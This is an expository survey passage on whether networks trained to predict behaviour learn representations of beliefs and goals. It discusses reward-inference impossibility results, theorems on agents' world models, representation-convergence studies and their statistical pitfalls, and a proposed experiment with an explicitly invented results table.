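| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | At every step, she wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates what she does and always picks what she hates most |

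Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only a little extra code to produce the policy, since it just has to apply one to the other. Similarly, a program that produces the policy needs only a little extra code to produce any of the three absurd pairs. For every pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour, therefore,

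$$K(\text{absurd pair})\;\le\;K(\pi)+\text{a little}\;\le\;K(p,R)+\text{a little more}.$$

The absurd pairs are thus always among the simplest. Simplicity also fails to rule out the pair in which the person wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in the opposite way, because describing it takes only two more minus signs than describing the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

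The argument has two weak points. First, program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Second, the researchers argue, but don't prove, that a sensible decomposition is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If sensible decompositions were simple too, a preference for simplicity would no longer favour the absurd ones, but it still couldn't choose between the two kinds.

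The theorem doesn't rule out that training a neural network to predict behaviour produces something like beliefs and desires. The shortest program for Lena's policy may well multiply a number for how much she likes A by a number for how likely she thinks A is to be open. Someone could call the whole program a planner and set all the rewards to zero, but the program would still contain both numbers. The theorem does show that accurate predictions alone can't justify calling one number a belief and the other a desire.

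A person's inner workings might justify choosing one explanation of their behaviour over another. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice plays poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Someone who could examine how she decides, and who knew what each part of the process stood for, might find out whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner. Probing a network that predicts Alice can reveal which explanation the network uses, but not which one is true of Alice.

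### Predicting behaviour in new environments

A wrong account of someone's mind is most harmful when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much an AI system's behaviour in a familiar environment reveals about what it will do in a new one. The paper makes the observer's task easier by assuming that the system has a causal model of the world, which correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment. It also assumes that the system always chooses what it expects to be best, and that the observer can measure what the system is trying to achieve.

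In the researchers' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. They built two world models that agree about everything observable in ordinary patients, then supposed that a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. The table shows the chance of a good outcome according to each model.

| Patients | Treatment | First world model | Second world model |
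|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed | 1 | 80% | 40% |

The system gives ordinary patients treatment 1 under either model. When the second drug is involved, it keeps to treatment 1 under the first model but switches to treatment 0 under the second. An observer who had seen only ordinary patients couldn't know which to expect.

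The observer can still learn something about the system's beliefs. From the data on ordinary patients, Bellot and colleagues calculated that the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage in the new situation must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Observing the system in more environments narrows such ranges, sometimes enough to rule out a decision. The ranges widen under weaker assumptions, for example to between −0.64 and 0.82 if the observer knows only that the system's real goal agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of good outcomes. Behaviour rules out nothing if something changes in an unspecified way or if the observer knows nothing about the system's goal.

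Some beliefs cannot be determined from behaviour, even in familiar surroundings. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the system believing that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group.

These limits don't depend on how a system works inside, so they should also apply to people who satisfy the assumptions. But people are often wrong about familiar surroundings, as Lena could have been about café A for months, and observers can't measure what people want. The ranges for people should therefore usually be wider.

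### Does a general predictor need beliefs and goals?

A theorem that sufficiently general predictors must represent people's beliefs and goals would go a long way towards answering the objection. The best-known related result is about agents that act, not networks that predict people. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict what its actions lead to. If $P$ is the true probability that an action has a certain result and $\hat P$ is the probability that researchers can extract from the agent's choices, then

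$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of steps in any goal, and the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. With $P=0.5$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075. Agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action don't need such a model.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, and people can't observe each other's minds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything. But extracting the world model also requires knowing the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues point out that earlier methods did the reverse and used a known world model to infer the goal. Someone watching the woman walk past café A knows neither her goal nor her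 world model.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to what the hypothesis needs. In his theorems, an agent with incomplete information bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose Lena stops at A on 80% of mornings with a sign and Mia on 20%, and their past behaviour reveals which woman is which. An agent whose memory keeps them apart can win 80% of its bets on whether they will stop. One whose memory treats them alike must bet the same way on both, and wins only 50% on average. Nayebi measures this loss as regret, the share of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up, which here is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. In general,

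$$\text{average regret}\;\ge\;q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the true probabilities are from 50% (0.3 in the example) and $q$ is how often the agent faces a bet on which its memory confuses two such cases. An agent with very low regret can therefore hardly ever confuse them.

The theorem covers only distinctions that the bets test. If no bet involves a sign, the agent can treat Mia and Lena alike without betting any worse. Even perfect betting doesn't always reveal the bettor's probabilities, because someone who thinks an event 60% likely can bet the same way as someone who thinks it 90% likely. Nayebi shows that offering the same bet at different odds solves this problem, which should matter less for networks trained on negative log-likelihood because it scores the probabilities directly.

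None of these theorems shows that a predictor must represent beliefs and goals as such. Nayebi's agent has to distinguish Mia from Lena, but it could do so with two arbitrary codes that have no separate parts for what each woman wants and what she believes. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of data can be written as two interacting agents, so a mathematical description in terms of agents may be optional.

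Nayebi also proves that if two separately trained agents have vanishingly low regret on the same bets and store no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must group past events in the same way. This gives some support to the idea that models share representations. However, the memories may encode those groups differently, so the theorem doesn't predict the similarity in arrangement that CKA measures.

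### More situations and more assumptions

One response is to observe people in more varied situations. The café sign example shows why this can work, and Bellot and colleagues' narrower ranges confirm it for a broad class of agents. According to Rawat and Rust, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices. If the rewards are known instead, choices can reveal beliefs. In Rawat and Rust's example, we can reasonably assume that a tennis server wants to win, so her serves reveal something about what she expects from each kind of serve.

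But these methods also rely on an assumption about how people choose, so variety alone is not enough. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and the absurd decompositions still fit. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed choices perfectly but give the wrong rewards, and so the wrong predictions for a new situation.

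Bayesian theory of mind, an approach developed by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, states its assumptions openly. A model simulates what a person with certain beliefs and desires would do, then works backwards from her action with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires}\mid\text{action})\;\propto\;P(\text{action}\mid\text{beliefs, desires})\;P(\text{beliefs, desires}).$$

Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour is also called inverse planning. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes its main assumption as the principle of rational action, which is that people tend to do what is likely to achieve their goals, given what they believe.

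Suppose an observer thinks the woman is equally likely to be Mia or Lena, and uses the earlier formula with $\sigma=1$ for both. When there is no sign, the formula gives Mia a 0.982 probability of walking to B and Lena a 0.731 probability. Seeing the woman walk to B therefore raises the probability that she is Mia only from 0.5 to 0.573. If she stops at A the next morning, when there is a sign, the probability that she is Lena rises from 0.427 to 0.976.

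The observer can be this confident partly because the list leaves out Vera. If the woman had walked past the sign, Vera's habit would have explained it at least as well as Mia's tastes. The observer could then favour Mia only by assuming beforehand that such habits are rare.

*Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* calls the model of Baker and colleagues a successful account of how people infer mental states, at least in simple settings with few possible beliefs and desires. That success is in predicting observers' judgements, which may be wrong about the person observed. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) objects that such models generally treat what the other person knows or believes as an input. This criticism seems too strong for the model of Baker and colleagues, which does infer beliefs, but it still requires a list of possible beliefs to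 start from.

Assumptions like these can be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps study that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Recommending a good route doesn't require knowing whether a driver avoids a bridge because she dislikes it or because she expects a queue, as long as her preferences and expectations stay the same.

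Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, although the theorem applies to human observers too. They conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A language model could learn these assumptions from its training text, where people constantly interpret one another. A network trained only on movements would need another source for them, such as its architecture. The network with separate channels for beliefs and desires got that division from its designers and their labels.

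### Asking her

The simplest way to find out why the woman walked on is to ask her. An answer like "I thought A was closed" fits Lena but not Mia. Text contains many such explanations, which gives language models a kind of evidence that ToMnet and V-JEPA lack.

Speech is behaviour too, though, and people use it for their own purposes. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of house buyers who pretend not to be interested to get a better deal, and sellers who respond by ignoring them. People can also mislead through their actions when they know someone is watching. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speaking is another action, so for any set of goals there is a planner that would produce the same words. They also doubt that people's judgements of their own rationality could settle the matter, since those judgements can depend on how the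 question is presented.

To learn what someone believes from what she says, we need to know what her words mean, but to learn what her words mean, we have to assume a good deal about what she believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this problem through the work of Quine, Davidson and Lewis. It rarely causes trouble between people who share a language. A false explanation also has to fit everything else a person says and does, so speech greatly reduces the number of plausible explanations, even if it can't reduce them to one.

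### Is there a further fact?

The objection assumes that there is a right answer about a person's beliefs and goals that prediction could miss. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation.

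Dennett's position takes something from both. We adopt what he calls the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about his view, explains that how well this works for a given observer is an objective matter, because behaviour contains real patterns that correspond to beliefs and desires. In his essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are real because they are good abstract objects. He contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but trivial.

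On this view, Mia and Lena still differ, since they respond differently to the sign. But if two accounts of a person fitted everything she would do in every possible situation, and were equally simple and useful, there might be no further fact about which was true. The mirror-image account, in which she wants the opposite and plans badly, would not be a serious rival, because taking the intentional stance means starting from the assumption that people are mostly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and Dennett can accept it as part of what it means to attribute beliefs.

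Dennett's view makes the objection less serious, but it doesn't establish the hypothesis, which is about what a network represents. A network could predict a person well without using the patterns that Dennett calls beliefs. Predicting well on familiar data also falls far short of predicting well in every possible situation. A reader commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* argues that a model that has to predict behaviour in new circumstances should mirror the actual causes of that behaviour as closely as possible. If so, someone who shares Dennett's view and someone who thinks beliefs are like viruses would often look for the same evidence. They could disagree about what Alice wanted if both explanations fitted everything she would ever do, but the two explanations predict different choices once she has seen Bob's cards.

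## How the cases compare and which test is missing

The table compares the seven cases on the five tests. "Untested" means that none of the main studies of that case ran the test on a mental state.

| Case | Decoded | Selective | Used | Transfers | Agreed on | True state known | Mental-state words in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on behaviour | Goals; beliefs only with labels | Untested | Partly | To new agents | Partly, across animals | For simulated agents | No |
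| Transformers trained on interacting automata | Yes | Partly | Yes, for most pairs | To new sequences only | Untested | Yes | No |
| Language models reading stories | Yes | Yes, but not specific to beliefs | Yes | Between stated and inferred beliefs | Similar mechanisms in several models | Yes | Yes |
| Chat models and their users | Yes, as the model's own guesses | Doubtful | Yes | Partly | Yes, against an easy baseline | No | Yes |
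| Emotion concepts in Claude | Yes | Partly | Yes | From stories to choices and code | Partly, with people's ratings | Only in written stories | Yes |
| Centaur | Untested | Untested | Untested | Predictions only | Weakly, with brain scans | No | Yes, before fine-tuning |
| Video, sensor and brain models | Tasks and bodily states only | Untested | Untested | To new people | Untested | Rarely | No |

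The last two columns matter most. Only the cases in the first two rows have both a known hidden state and training data that contain no words for it, and their agents are simulations much simpler than people. In the three cases where a network clearly uses something like a human belief or emotion, the network had already been trained on a vast amount of writing about beliefs and emotions. The existing evidence therefore can't show whether networks learn about minds by predicting behaviour or from people's descriptions of minds.

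Most of the untested cells are in the bottom two rows, which also have the most recorded human behaviour. These gaps reflect what researchers have tried, so they don't count against the hypothesis. Transfer has mostly been to new individuals or new wordings. Transfer to new kinds of task is rarer, and was limited when Oh and Gobet tested it on Psych-201.

### Do separately trained models converge?

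Agreement between models has the weakest evidence of the five tests, despite a large literature on it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Images and text are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that large enough networks recover the reality that produces them. If mental states are part of that reality, models of text, video and choices might come to represent them in similar ways.

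Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more.

To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that the vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two models, the score for $n$ items is

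$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Their mathematical argument also holds strictly only if each kind of data preserves all the information about the underlying events. They acknowledge that no image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Similarly, a video of Mia and Lena walking past the café doesn't show which of them thinks it is closed. A video model would have different information from a language model given both women's diaries, so there is no reason to expect the two models to converge on what each woman believes.

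Researchers disagree about the evidence published since then. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) points out that most of the evidence concerns broad similarities, and that the limits appear when descriptions share a general meaning but differ in detail.

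*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the models many more candidate neighbours. With 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be whatever other vehicle is available, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. With millions of items, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks one of the same make. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

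Agreement between text and images stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. They conclude that language and vision models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but the benefit levelled off after 100 to 250 words. The researchers also found that recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests matched vision models less closely than expected from the earlier trend.

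Beliefs are often details in this sense. The two versions of Noor's story differ only in whether she sees the swap. Two models could both place these stories near other café stories, and score well on agreement, without either representing what Noor believes. A useful comparison would test whether both models place the story in which Noor is mistaken closer to other stories about mistakes than to the version in which she isn't.

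### High scores for uninteresting reasons

Similarity scores can also be high when two networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. One is the width of the networks, meaning how many numbers they use to represent each input. Suppose two networks each produce $d$ random, unrelated numbers for each of $n$ inputs. Their expected CKA is roughly

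$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Two sources of pure noise that each produce 1,000 numbers per input would get a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs, but about 0.01 on 100,000 inputs. Wider networks can therefore appear to agree more than narrower ones just because researchers tested both on the same number of inputs.

The other cause is searching for the best-matching layers. If two networks have 30 layers each, there are 900 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 900 scores will usually be well above average even if none of the similarities is real. Larger models tend to have both more layers and wider ones, so both problems can produce a false trend towards convergence.

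Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which input in one model goes with which input in the other, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and the real score $s$ is higher than $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For example, if $\tau$ is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20. Scores below $\tau$ become zero. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances between them.

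*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement comes from tests of different strength. According to their analysis, correcting for the search through layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, and the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They also say that at least part of the fall Koepke and colleagues found comes from comparing ever closer neighbours. Whether models converge in their overall arrangement therefore remains open.

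Even a corrected score doesn't show what information two models share. For example, the user vectors that Holmov and colleagues compared may share only information about the topic of a conversation. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need a more restricted shuffle. For user models, this could mean shuffling only among conversations on the same topic, and for Noor, only among stories about the same café.

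*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for agreement about reality unless something determines what a representation is about. The paper suggests examining how models use their representations in tasks. For mental states, that means checking that each model uses the representation to predict behaviour before testing whether two models share it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored, so there is little work to build on.

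### Testing what a model learns easily

The inductive-bias probe of Vafa and colleagues tests how a network generalises from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe tests what information the network contains. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another from the same examples. If pretraining has given a network a model of the Othello board, the network should readily learn new tasks whose answers depend on the board.

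The method gives every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the network on a small number of labelled games, record its outputs for other games, and repeat this with many sets of labels. The network should respect the state, which means giving the same output for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. It should also distinguish states, which means not consistently giving the same output for different boards. This second requirement is needed because a network that always outputs 1 would meet the first.

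Vafa and colleagues scaled both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining therefore made the transformer excellent at choosing legal moves but did not make the board a more natural basis for new tasks. In a simpler world, where an agent moves along a line with five positions, pretraining raised the scores of an LSTM, an older type of network, from 0.46 to 0.78 on the first measure and from 0.72 to 0.92 on the second.

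Their best-known example is about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

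Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's setup. Its input divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so at first neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's theory.

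A network may therefore fail to find the underlying law because of its design, not because it was trained to predict. But limiting a network's memory may not work for predicting people, because a person's belief may depend on something she saw last week, whereas a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one.

Researchers could adapt the inductive-bias probe to people by replacing boards with combinations of belief and desire. In the café example, a woman may think café A is open or closed, and may prefer A or B, which makes four combinations. The researchers would give each combination an arbitrary label, fine-tune a network to predict the labels from a few people's histories, and test it on other people's histories. If the network generalises by mental state, it should give the same label to a woman who read that A had closed and one who heard it from a friend, provided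 they prefer the same café.

Distinguishing mental states is the harder requirement. A network trained to predict the next action could treat Mia and Lena alike when there is no sign, as the Othello networks tended to do with boards that allow the same moves. The researchers should therefore report separate scores for pairs of people about to do the same thing and pairs about to do different things. The researchers would also need to know what each person believes and wants.

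### The missing experiment

Three recent projects each have part of what is needed. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict what someone will do in one psychological task from their behaviour in another, and tests it on new participants and withheld tasks. *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces* (2026) combines a player's behaviour in several tasks from a cleaning game into one representation and uses it to predict the player's strategy in another task. It also checks the method on simulated players whose types are known. *PsyWorld* (2026) predicts new participants' next actions from questionnaire profiles and their current situation, and treats its internal codes as predictive summaries rather than psychological causes.

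These projects concern what distinguishes one person from another over time. An experiment on beliefs also has to control what people know at a particular moment. It could use twelve computer games of different kinds, such as searching rooms, choosing between uncertain rewards, and trading with another player. If 20,000 people each played four of the games for 15 minutes and took 250 actions in each, the experiment would record 20 million actions, more than in Psych-101 but fewer than in Psych-201.

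The training data would record positions, objects, directions of view and key presses as numbers, without instructions, conversations or names for mental states. The researchers would train a network only to predict what happens next. They would withhold three whole games and the data from 4,000 people, half of them from countries that do not appear in the training data, leaving about 12 million actions for pretraining.

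In one game, a player puts a key in a red box and walks across the room. The computer then moves the key to a blue box, and a coin toss decides whether she can see this. If she misses the move, she should still believe the key is in the red box. The network would receive the whole record, including the move she missed, so it could not predict her behaviour just by assuming she knows the facts.

A probe could still pass the test by detecting whether a player was looking when the key moved. In some rounds, she should therefore miss the move but learn about it from a sound or from another player's behaviour. The researchers would occasionally ask players where they think the key is, and keep the answers out of the training data. The answers would show how often players forgot, guessed or weren't paying attention.

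The experiment should vary goals separately from beliefs. For several rounds at a time, some players would earn money for finding the key and others would lose money for finding it. The network would not receive the payment rules, so it would have to infer the goal from behaviour. The games also need moments when a player discovers her mistake, so that different beliefs eventually lead to different behaviour.

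After pretraining, the researchers would freeze the network and train linear probes to recover players' beliefs in the withheld games. They would increase the number of labelled rounds from 10 to 30, 100 and so on, until a probe reached 80% accuracy on new players, where guessing would give 50%. They would do the same for three comparison models. The first is an identical but untrained network. The second is an identical network trained on non-human sequences in the same format, such as weather records and factory logs. The third is a general language model that reads the records as text. The results in the table are invented.

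| Model | Labels needed if the hypothesis is right | Labels needed if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human behaviour | 100 | 1,000 |
| Trained on non-human sequences | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Untrained | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| General language model | 150 | 150 |

The comparison with non-human sequences is the most important, because learning to predict almost anything may produce features that help with new tasks. The language model was trained on text about minds, so its result would show how much those descriptions help, but would not test the hypothesis directly. One round from each of the 2,000 players from new countries would be enough to estimate accuracy to within about two percentage points. Adding the inductive-bias probe's arbitrary labels would test whether beliefs and goals are a natural basis for new tasks.

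The researchers would also have to change the decoded belief, because a low number of labels would not show that the network uses it. If a player wants the key and has not seen it move, the network should predict that she will open the red box. If the researchers replace the decoded belief "red" with "blue", the network should predict that she will open the blue box instead. Its prediction of what is inside each box should not change, since the edit does not move the key. If the player loses money by finding the key, the same edit should make the network predict that she is more likely to open the red box. These results would be good evidence that the network combines a belief with a goal.

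The coin toss also shows how large the effect should be. Suppose that among players who want the key, 90% of those who saw the move open the blue box, and 10% of those who missed it do. The edit should then raise the predicted probability from 0.10 to 0.90. An edit that raised it only to 0.58 would produce 60% of the right change. Edits along random directions should have little effect. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with networks of different designs trained on different games, and compare how the networks arrange rounds that differ only in what the player believes.

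The hypothesis would be weakened if the network trained on human behaviour predicted people well but needed as many labels in the withheld games as the one trained on non-human sequences. It would also be weakened if changing the decoded belief did not change the predicted action. To check that the method can work, the researchers should first run it on simulated players with known beliefs. They should also vary the length of the network's memory and repeat the training with a quarter and half of the data. If more data kept improving predictions without reducing the number of labels needed, a shortage of data would be a poor explanation for the failure.
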